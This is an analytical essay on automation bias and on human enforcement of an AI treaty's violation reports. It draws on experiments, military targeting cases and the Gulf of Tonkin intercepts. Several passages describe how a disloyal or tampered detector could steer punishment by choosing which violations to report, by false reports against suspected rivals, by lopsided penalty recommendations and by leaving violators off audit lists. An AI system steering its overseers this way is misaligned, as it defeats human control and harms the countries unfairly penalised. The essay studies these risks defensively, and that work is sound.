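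Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains the comparison in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, but more detailed information eliminated the difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He criticises legal scholars for assuming that humans will rubber-stamp machine recommendations without testing this. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

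It is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically find a machine more credible than a person, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. Someone who approves fewer AI recommendations may be rejecting the incorrect ones, or may be rejecting correct and incorrect ones alike.

The Israeli result is also compatible with Tao's. Suppose 9% of people would launch an attack with no advice, 31% after a false AI warning, and 40% after the same warning from a human officer. A researcher who compared the AI with no advice would correctly find that it had a large effect, and one who compared it with the officer would correctly find algorithm aversion. The comparison with no advice is more informative about who really decides, because it measures how much the report changes the outcome. An official who follows human inspectors more readily than a detector may still let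 the detector's reports determine most decisions.

Algorithm aversion can let real violations go unpunished, and it might also give a country that plans to cheat a reason to provoke false alarms, for example by making lawful computing work look suspicious. After investigators had cleared the country several times, officials might be less likely to believe a true report.

In the Israeli experiments, high collateral damage made participants particularly reluctant to act on the AI's intelligence. Demanding stronger evidence before a more harmful action would not be aversion to AI if participants did so regardless of who supplied the evidence. They may have considered the AI less reliable, or felt less able to defend a decision based on its intelligence.

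### Advice that fits what people already believe

People show *selective adherence* when they follow advice that matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes and give less weight to advice that doesn't. In experiments on judging schoolteachers, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They showed no automation bias overall, but they were inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert.

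*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system, which recommends where or how police should act. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Relying on intuition in this way lets officers resist a faulty recommendation that seems wrong to them, but it also means a sound recommendation may do little to correct a mistaken belief.

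Officials from rival governments would already hold strong beliefs when they read a violation report. Suppose a detector sends an official 100 reports about a rival and 100 about an ally, and 90 of each are true. The official approves every report about the rival and rejects half of those about the ally at random. The rival receives ten undeserved penalties, and the ally escapes 45 deserved ones. The official's overall approval rate is 75%, which might look like healthy scepticism to someone who didn't separate the figures by country.

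In this example the detector treats both countries equally, and the bias comes from the people deciding whether to enforce. Human enforcement can therefore make an even-handed detector's results less fair. A disloyal detector could exploit the same tendency by making false reports about whichever country the deciders already suspect, since they would be less likely to check those reports.

### Experts doing their own work

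*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In many experiments, participants do an unfamiliar task in which they have no stake, and the survey examines whether this helps to explain the conflicting results.

Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The studies' tasks included predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, which the workers had no experience of and no reason to care about. The workers earn more by finishing quickly, so accepting the machine's answer may have been a sensible way to save time. Two other studies used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks that were not part of their work. Studies in which experts did something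 close to their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four studies that found no bias.

This explanation is plausible but loose. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies with bias, but the groups they describe add up to ten, so they appear to have counted one twice. Counting studies also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one, and a study with few experts may find no bias because its sample was too small to detect it. Experts at work differ from online workers in motivation, knowledge and accountability, so the review cannot show which of these made the difference.

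Experts still sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists changed 38 estimates for the worse by following the AI, about 7% of the estimates they made with its help. The researchers note that studies in other areas of medicine have found rates between 6% and 11%. The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the chance that an expert follows a wrong recommendation must be higher.

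Rosbach and colleagues also imposed a time limit on half of the images. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made their errors larger. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Overall, the AI improved the experts' performance and offset some of the harm from time pressure.

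In other medical research, wrong advice does noticeable but limited harm. A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that clinicians were 26% more likely to make an incorrect judgment when a decision-support system gave them wrong advice. If doctors would otherwise be wrong in 20% of cases, such advice would make them wrong in about 25%.

### The conditions a treaty decider would face

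How much people defer to a machine evidently depends on the person, the case and the machine's record. A treaty body would encounter some conditions that increase deference and others that reduce it.

| Condition | Effect on deference | Would a treaty decider face it? |
|---|---|---|
| No visible errors so far | Increases it | Probably, if the detector is accurate or its errors stay hidden |
| A false alarm that came to light | Reduces it | Occasionally, or in training |
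| Skill at judging the case unaided | Reduces it | Only with access to the evidence |
| Difficult or complex cases | Increases it | Yes |
| Little time to decide | Often increases it, but results conflict | For urgent shutdowns more than for sanctions |
| Serious harm from acting wrongly | Makes people warier of AI than of human advice | For penalties more than for inspections |
| Advice that fits existing beliefs | Increases it | Yes, especially between rivals |

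Access to evidence may be the most important of these. The nuclear crisis participants could read all 25 indicators, and the pathologists could examine the images. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder aircraft rounds from their main analysis because one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice. An official who receives only a signed verdict from a sealed auditor can never check it either, so the cadets' low error rate is a poor guide to how such an official would behave.

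With access, the official's expertise would matter more. A pathologist has years of practice at reading slides, but at first nobody would have much practice at judging violations of a new AI treaty. Diplomats who had attended a few briefings on AI might be at the point on Horowitz and Kahn's curve where people trust AI most. Engineers who had inspected data centres would be better able to notice a mistake, if they had handled enough cases to trust their own judgment.

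Governments can usually spend weeks considering sanctions, but a report that a company is training a prohibited model might call for action before the training finishes. Rosbach and colleagues point out that research on time pressure is mixed, with some studies finding that it reduces reliance on automation. Urgency would leave a treaty body's members less time to check a report, but it might not always make them defer to the detector.

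Most of the experiments tested people individually, but under a treaty a committee might make the decision. If each of five officials had a 31% chance of supporting a strike after a false warning, as in Tao's experiment, and they judged independently, a majority would support it only about 18% of the time. But officials who read the same report probably won't make their mistakes independently. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews that received wrong automated cues. They followed those cues more often than crews using a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. A committee that behaved this way would lose much of the protection its extra members should provide. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful strike would return to 31%.

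## How officials and soldiers have acted on machine reports

Missile crews, intelligence officers, judges and social workers have all had to decide whether to act on a machine's report or advice. Some approved a wrong report within a minute, while others rejected one or gradually stopped following the advice. Their decisions test whether people also defer to machines when lives are at stake, although investigators know much less than an experimenter would about what each person saw and thought.

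### Patriot missiles and the Navy's Aegis system

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. In automatic mode, it fires at threats unless someone stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats but a person decides whether to fire, much as the proposed treaty arrangement leaves punishment to people.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Kahn and colleagues note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

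In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had misclassified the plane as a radar-homing missile heading for the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

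The crew did make a check, but the silence seemed to confirm the report. This is a borderline case under the strict definition of automation bias, which requires available evidence against the machine. It also shows that a second source gives little protection if its failure looks like confirmation.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures. It criticised the displays, the software and the way the Army operated the system. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic mode the default, and critics said training consisted of rote drills and neglected judgment. The Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues argue that all this led operators to trust the system without question, which fits the experimental finding that people defer more to a system with a good record.

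Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's practice with the Navy's. Aegis, the air-defence system on many US warships, has similar automatic modes, but several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. Because the technology is so similar, Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference in how far operators trust it to each service's rules and training.

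The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, and deferring to it would have saved the passengers. But the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

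A few incidents in different wars can't show which service's approach is safer, especially without a count of how often crews correctly held their fire. The 1991 manual also required sailors to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it did not give the correct identification signal and time was short. Crews who distrust their equipment may still fire too readily if they must treat unidentified aircraft as hostile.

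### Lavender in Gaza

+972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, reported in 2024 that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the magazine's finding that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that up to 10% of its identifications were wrong.

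The magazine's article, by Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the article, officers checked mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This would catch a woman the system had marked, but not a male civilian it had mistaken for a militant. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 100 targets in 33 minutes, and at the reported error rate about ten would be wrong.

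The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot see the approval records that could settle the dispute.

If the officers' account is accurate, they deferred to Lavender partly because army policy allowed it. Abraham's sources said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. They also said the army did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name would then have been following procedure, and training him to resist automation bias would have changed little.

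The reported policy also implies that killing a wrongly identified person is less than nine times as bad as failing to kill a real militant. Otherwise, a 90% chance of being right would not justify a strike under the rule that people should act when the probability exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). The calculation leaves out harm to bystanders, which would make a strike worse even when the identification was right.

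### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials have said that at least 175 people died. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base. A fence had separated the two for about a decade, but data from the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters overseeing the war, used the old data to set the coordinates.

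Accounts differ on the part AI played. The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. But a former senior defence official cautioned the Post against assuming that Maven had anything to do with the school strike, because the site was probably already on an older list. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

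Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, likewise reports that people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images. He adds that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites such as a naval base. O'Connor, however, refers to media reports that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

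Minab is therefore weak evidence that people defer to AI in particular, but better evidence that they accept a database entry even when they have several ways to check it. US targets normally go through legal review and need a senior commander's approval. Intelligence officers are also supposed to update old data with recent images. Albergotti explains that reviewers look over the targets again in the last day or two before a strike, and that they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. An internet search could also have revealed the school.

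A letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the military label as early as 2019. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst's note was in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database.

The Pentagon's platform for developing targets also contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen writes in his CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

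If these sources are right, the commanders accepted their computers' target listing but dismissed the computers' warning that it was old. They seem to have followed whichever output let the work continue. An official who already wants to punish a rival might likewise accept the finding in a violation report and ignore a note that the evidence for it is weak.

The pace of the campaign probably made checking harder. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though planners had chosen many of them long before. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have received a fresh review. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the material on each target.

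People made a similar mistake before such software existed. During the Kosovo war in 1999, according to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. This kind of deference requires only that the next person in the chain expects the source to have done the checking.

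Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. Cohen writes that as of early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Until someone establishes what went wrong, the people approving targets have little chance to learn which of their sources to doubt.

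### Stanislav Petrov's reasons for doubt

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide whether to tell his superiors that an attack was under way. He told them that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

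Petrov was never certain that he was right, but he gave several reasons for his decision in later interviews, including ones with The Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The warning system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Other operators had also told him they could see no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer.

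The report of only five missiles was itself evidence of a false alarm. Suppose 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while 50% of false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five would then multiply the odds of a false alarm by 50. Petrov could reason this way without knowing how the satellites worked, because he knew what an attack should look like.

An official who understood how companies train large AI models might likewise notice that a reported violation made no sense. But if the detector sent only a signed verdict, the official would have no details to judge. A rival who had tampered with the detector would also try to make its false reports believable, whereas the false report caused by sunlight on clouds was accidental and looked unlikely.

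Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. Like the analyst in the case of the Chinese ship, he stood between the machine and the people who would decide. His superiors might also have rejected the warning. He told the BBC that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. If so, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

### Child-welfare screeners and bail judges

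Less dramatic decisions provide better evidence because researchers can study thousands of them. Child-abuse hotlines in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call screeners decide which calls the county should investigate. Since 2016, a statistical model has given screeners a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. The county investigates the highest-scoring calls by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

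A software fault caused the model to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that screeners saw with the ones the model should have produced. The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they followed its recommendations less often when the score was wrong, even when overruling a recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

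These screeners rejected wrong reports more often than right ones, so they were not simply accepting whatever the tool reported. They had the information to do this, since they knew what the caller had said and could look up county records on the family, including criminal history and earlier contact with child-welfare services. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), summarizing the study, adds that they used their experience and outside information to select cases for investigation even when the score was low. A low score is like a detector reporting nothing, so the screeners were also avoiding omission errors.

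In this study, however, a "wrong" score is only one that the model miscalculated, and a screener who rejected it could still have misjudged the danger to the child. The fault also left the county's records intact, so screeners could notice that a score did not fit the records. They would have had more trouble noticing an error in the records themselves, like the outdated label on the school in Minab.

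People can also drift away from a machine's advice, as judges in Kentucky did. A 2011 state law required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to keep a defendant in jail before trial. The law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases in the state. The law considerably changed how judges set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and over time they returned to their previous habits.

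The Kentucky judges' return to old habits is evidence that people do not inevitably defer more as they get used to a machine. The judges kept real authority, but that does not mean they used it well. They may have learned when the scores were unreliable, or they may have preferred their own judgment regardless.

### Why some people deferred and others did not

The objection's first premise claims that people approve nearly every report, but only the disputed account of Lavender describes this. Across the other cases, people sometimes deferred to the machine, under widely varying conditions.

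| Case | Time to decide | Evidence besides the report | Workload | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew, 2003 | About a minute | A query to the aircraft, which went unanswered | Watching for missile attacks | Their own deaths, if the threat was real |
| Lavender, by the officers' account | About 20 seconds | Underlying intelligence, which they did not have to read | Dozens of targets a day | Slower approval of targets |
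| Minab | At least a day for the last review | Recent satellite images and public websites | More than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war | Delay at the start of a war |
| Petrov | A few minutes | The small number of missiles and other operators | One alarm | Lost warning time, if the attack was real |
| Allegheny screeners | Enough to search the records | The call and county records | 15,000 calls a year across the county | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores |
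| Kentucky judges | Often minutes | Charges and criminal history | Many routine cases | Giving a reason |

Time pressure alone does not explain the pattern. Petrov rejected a false alarm within minutes, while the officers planning the Minab strike had at least a day for their last review and much longer before that. The British Post Office scandal is an even clearer example of people deferring without a deadline. A faulty accounting system reported that money was missing from local branches, and 736 branch managers were wrongly prosecuted, according to Kahn and colleagues. The system did not use AI, but it reported violations and humans enforced on its reports, which is the arrangement proposed for treaties.

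Prosecutors and courts had months to consider each case. Kahn and colleagues argue that people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence to the contrary, including the improbability that hundreds of managers had turned to theft. But a court trying one manager could not easily see this pattern, which was visible only across all the cases. A treaty body that judged each report separately could miss a similar pattern.

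Independent evidence seems to matter more than time, if people use it. The Allegheny screeners routinely consulted the records, and Petrov compared the alarm with what he knew about nuclear strategy. In Minab the evidence existed, but someone would have had to stop and look at it. Workload is probably part of the reason, since Petrov gave a single alarm his full attention, while each target in Iran was one of thousands.

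The consequences of disagreeing with the machine also differed. Allegheny screeners who disagreed had to do some extra work and talk to a supervisor, and they still overruled wrong scores. The Patriot crew believed that a missile might be about to hit them, so waiting for more evidence seemed dangerous. Most treaty violations would not threaten officials this directly, but an official who believed that a rival was about to complete a dangerous AI system might feel similar pressure.

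People may also choose the option that is less likely to get them blamed. A Kentucky judge may face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, but hardly anyone notices when a judge jails a person who would have done nothing wrong. The tool mostly encouraged release, so fear of blame would have pushed judges away from its advice. In Minab, approving a listed target may have been easier to defend than holding one back at the start of a war. Petrov chose the option that would have been harder to defend if he had been wrong. He was right, but his superiors still reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date.

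A treaty official who approves a false report can blame the detector, while one who rejects a true report must explain the decision alone. Officials would therefore lean toward approval, unless the accused country is so powerful that a false accusation would have serious consequences. It may also never be clear which person is to blame for a wrongful decision. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* lists the school attack among the cases the experts examined, but The Washington Post could not establish who had approved the school as a target.

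### Decisions that nobody remembers

Journalists and historians write about disasters and famous rescues, but seldom about an officer who spots a mistake in a report and deletes it. Well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often people defer to machine reports. Suppose officials receive 100 false reports, reject 80 and act on 20. If all 20 wrongful actions become public but only two of the 80 correct rejections do, officials appear to catch 9% of false reports (2 of 22) when they actually catch 80%.

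The public can also see too few of the mistakes. The destruction of a school is hard to hide, but sanctions against an innocent country may never be recognized as a mistake if the country cannot prove its innocence. If only two of the 20 wrongful actions came to light, the public would see two failures and two rescues, and still would not know the true rate.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The analyst's 2019 note now seems decisive, but analysts may have recorded similar doubts about many sites that really were military. If most older entries in the target database carried an alert, a single alert would have given commanders little information. To judge whether ignoring the alerts was unreasonable, an investigator would need to know how many there were and how often they mattered.

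The studies in Allegheny County and Kentucky largely avoid these problems because they cover ordinary decisions, whether or not anything went wrong. But their settings differ greatly from treaty enforcement. A screener's decision leads to an investigation rather than a penalty, and a bail judge deals with individuals rather than a rival government. In addition, nobody was tampering with the scores to deceive the people who read them.

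## Control through the choice of what to report

The experiments and real cases only partly support the objection's first premise, since people defer to machines some of the time. The second premise doesn't depend on deference, because a detector that selects which cases to report can determine who gets punished even if the people who read its reports never make a mistake.

### Correct decisions and unequal punishment

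Suppose two states sign an agreement. Each has 5,000 computing sites, and 100 of those sites are breaking the rules. The detector raises no false alarms, but it flags 90 of the violations in State A and only 45 in State B. The deciders investigate every report thoroughly, correctly confirm it, and impose the same penalty each time.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in violation | 100 | 100 |
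| Violations flagged and punished | 90 | 45 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 55 |
| Unflagged sites | 4,910 | 4,955 |
| Share of unflagged sites in violation | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The two states broke the rules equally often, but State A received twice as many penalties as the other. The deciders were neither biased nor careless, and anyone who reviewed all 135 decisions would find no errors.

The difference also changes the incentive to cheat. Suppose a company gains $60 million from a violation and keeps the money even if it is caught, and the penalty is $100 million. The expected penalty is $90 million in State A and $45 million in State B, so cheating loses money in State A but makes money in State B.

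The deciders can't discover the problem from the reports, because the number of reports depends on both the number of violations and the share that the detector catches. State B would generate 45 reports if it had 100 violations and the detector caught 45% of them. It would also generate 45 if it had 50 violations and the detector caught 90% of them, as it does in State A, and then State B would deserve its better record. Telling these cases apart requires information about the violations that the detector doesn't report, so even deciders on guard against omission errors would need a source other than the detector.

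Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias. If only patients with a positive first test get the definitive test, doctors never learn how many sick patients the first test missed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance. In the example, every report is right, but the detector has caught only 135 of 200 violations.

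### Missed cases that follow a pattern

A detector can favour one group without anyone intending it to. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not remote. The model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a researcher who checked only the flagged advertisements would have thought the labels were excellent. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, which happens to be the share of violations that the detector misses in State B.

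The model tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work near the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Better-paid jobs have longer advertisements, so the missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones the model caught. As a result, the pay advantage of remote work looked nearly 40% smaller than it was. A treaty detector might similarly miss more violations in a country whose companies keep longer records, or keep them in a language the detector reads less well. If a rival tampered with the detector to produce the same pattern, the reports would look the same.

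Tax enforcement is an example with real penalties. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS, the US tax agency, audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not know taxpayers' race. Most of the disparity came from audits by mail, for which an automated database flags a possible problem and generates the letter, according to *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

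A gap in audit rates does not by itself prove unfairness, because groups may differ in how often they underpay. But an official could handle each audit correctly and never notice the gap. The IRS lacked information about race. Treaty officials would know which country each report concerned, but not how many violations occurred in each country, which is harder to estimate because violators try to hide them.

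### Control over the available responses

A detector may also influence punishment by recommending a response that the deciders can only accept or reject. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this kind of power in local referendums on public spending. Officials propose a budget, and if voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The officials, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, want the largest budget that a majority will approve. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level.

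Suppose a violation report recommends suspending a site for some number of months, and the deciders must either accept that length or do nothing. They think four months is right. If they consider a suspension that is too long as bad as one too short by the same amount, they will accept anything up to eight months, because eight is as far from four as zero is. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume this symmetry. Without it, the limit might be higher or lower than eight, but the deciders would still accept some suspensions longer than they wanted.

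With symmetry, an ideal response *x* and a fallback *q* below it, the limit is:

longest acceptable suspension = 2*x* − *q*

The agenda setter can get more when the fallback is worse for the voters. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, oddly, that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without a vote, because rejecting a proposal would no longer mean losing the service entirely. A treaty could apply this idea by making three months the default penalty for any violation that the deciders confirm. The most the agenda setter could get would then fall from eight months to five. The default should apply only after the deciders confirm the violation, because otherwise a false report would bring a penalty even if they rejected it.

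The deciders in the example would also accept a suspension that was much too short, since one month is closer to their ideal than no suspension. A biased detector could therefore recommend eight months for each violation it flagged in State A and one month for each in State B. The deciders would impose 720 months of suspension on State A and 45 on State B, a ratio of 16 to 1, and would consider each suspension at least as good as the only alternative, no suspension.

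This favouritism is easier to catch than missed violations, because the recommendations are on file and anyone can compare them. It also disappears if a decider can propose four months. The detector would have the most control over deciders who lacked the time or information to draft their own response, such as a committee that received only a signed verdict and a deadline. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues more generally that AI systems exercise authority by shaping people's options before anyone makes a final decision.

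### The Gulf of Tonkin intercepts

The people who prepare a report can also select within a single case, by leaving out the evidence on one side. A historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, concluded that the agency did this in August 1964.

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack, which had not happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes in response, and Congress passed a resolution that he used to expand the war in Vietnam. Robert Hanyok, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history that the NSA declassified in 2005, found that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night of the reported attack salvaging two boats damaged in the first battle.

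Hanyok identified 122 relevant intelligence products, such as translations and reports of intercepted messages. The NSA had relied on only 15 of them to maintain its official account. He concluded that the agency gave the Johnson administration only intercepts that supported the claim of an attack. He also found that a chronology the NSA compiled that October used six of the 59 products relating to the supposed second attack, the only ones that could suggest aggressive intentions. The other 53 included reports of the salvage work and evidence that the North Vietnamese did not know where the destroyers were. When congressional committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, the NSA gave them material from the chronology but not those 53 products.

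On 6 August, after the strikes, an official told the NSA that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara considered its latest summary insufficient. The agency urgently asked its listening posts for more intercepts and asked the team aboard the Maddox for proof of an attack, but the team had none. McNamara's doubts had prompted a search for more evidence, but the NSA looked for evidence that supported its existing view.

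Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, disputed much of this in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no second attack but denied that the agency had withheld or skewed anything. He said it had sent all of its intercepts to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others, and that the chronology was only an internal history. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, replied that the chronology came from a review for the heads of two intelligence agencies, and criticised Giles for citing no sources. Hanyok had earlier ruled out a conspiracy involving manufactured evidence. He still had no single document that proved intent, but he thought the mishandling was "most likely deliberate".

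Even if Giles is right, officials would have had to piece the story together from dozens of documents during a crisis. Whoever wrote the summaries would still have strongly influenced what officials believed.

Selection was one problem, and another was a false report that helped cause the strikes. On the afternoon of 4 August, McNamara and the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific discussed the possibility that no attack had taken place. They became convinced that one had when they learned of an intercept in which the North Vietnamese appeared to report that they had "sacrificed two ships". A listening post in the Philippines had translated this as two comrades, and the NSA had combined two separate messages into one. The chronology came too late to affect the strikes, but hours before McNamara gave the order, a listening post had reported that the supposed attackers were towing a boat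 for repairs.

In September, two other American destroyers fired at what they took to be enemy boats in the same waters. The Joint Chiefs ordered a search of the area for the next morning. The search found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. The commander of the destroyers in August had requested a similar daylight search, but McNamara ordered the strikes without waiting for it.

### What random audits would find

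A treaty body could look for missed violations in the same way, by sending inspectors to a random sample of the sites the detector did not flag. If the inspectors find any, the deciders will know the reports are incomplete.

If they find none, the same limit applies as for clean audits of data-centre traffic. After *n* clean checks, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who boasted of having no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications may still have a complication rate of up to 3%.

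In State B, 55 of the 4,955 unflagged sites are in violation, or about 1.1%. The chance that 300 random checks find none of them is:

(1 − 0.0111)^300 ≈ 3.5%

In State B, the inspectors would find at least one missed violation more than 96% of the time, and 3.3 on average. In State A, where only 0.2% of unflagged sites are in violation, they would find none 54% of the time, and 0.6 on average. They would find more in State B than in State A nearly 90% of the time. Random audits can therefore reveal a bias that even careful reading of the reports would not.

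Inspectors would learn much less from the audits about the size of the bias. If they found three violations among 300 unflagged sites in State B, the 95% confidence interval for the number that the detector missed would run from about 10 to 143. If they found none, the violation rate among unflagged sites could still be as high as 1%, or about 50 missed violations, which is more than the 45 that the detector reported there. To rule out more than ten missed violations, the number missed in State A, inspectors would need to check about 1,500 sites, or 30% of the unflagged sites, and find no violations.

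The audits would also do little to even out the penalties. Including those for violations that inspectors found, State B would receive about 48 penalties and State A about 91. The audits would mainly help by showing the parties that the detector was missing violations in State B, so that they could correct or replace it.

Farahat points out that a simple random sample contains almost no missed cases when such cases are rare, and recommends checking more heavily where they are most likely. Suppose electricity records identify 1,000 unflagged sites in State B that use unusual amounts of power, and these sites include 50 of the 55 missed violations. Checking 300 of them at random would find 15 violations on average, compared with 3.3 if the 300 were drawn from all unflagged sites. Inspectors would still have to visit some of the other unflagged sites, because otherwise violators could avoid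 inspection by keeping their power use down.

### Independent samples and capable inspectors

These calculations assume that the detector has no influence over which sites the inspectors visit. A disloyal detector that maintains the list of sites could leave off the 55 violators, and inspectors would find none of them whether they made 300 checks or 3,000. Using the detector's risk scores to choose the sample would create a similar problem, because a violation it failed to recognise would probably have a low score.

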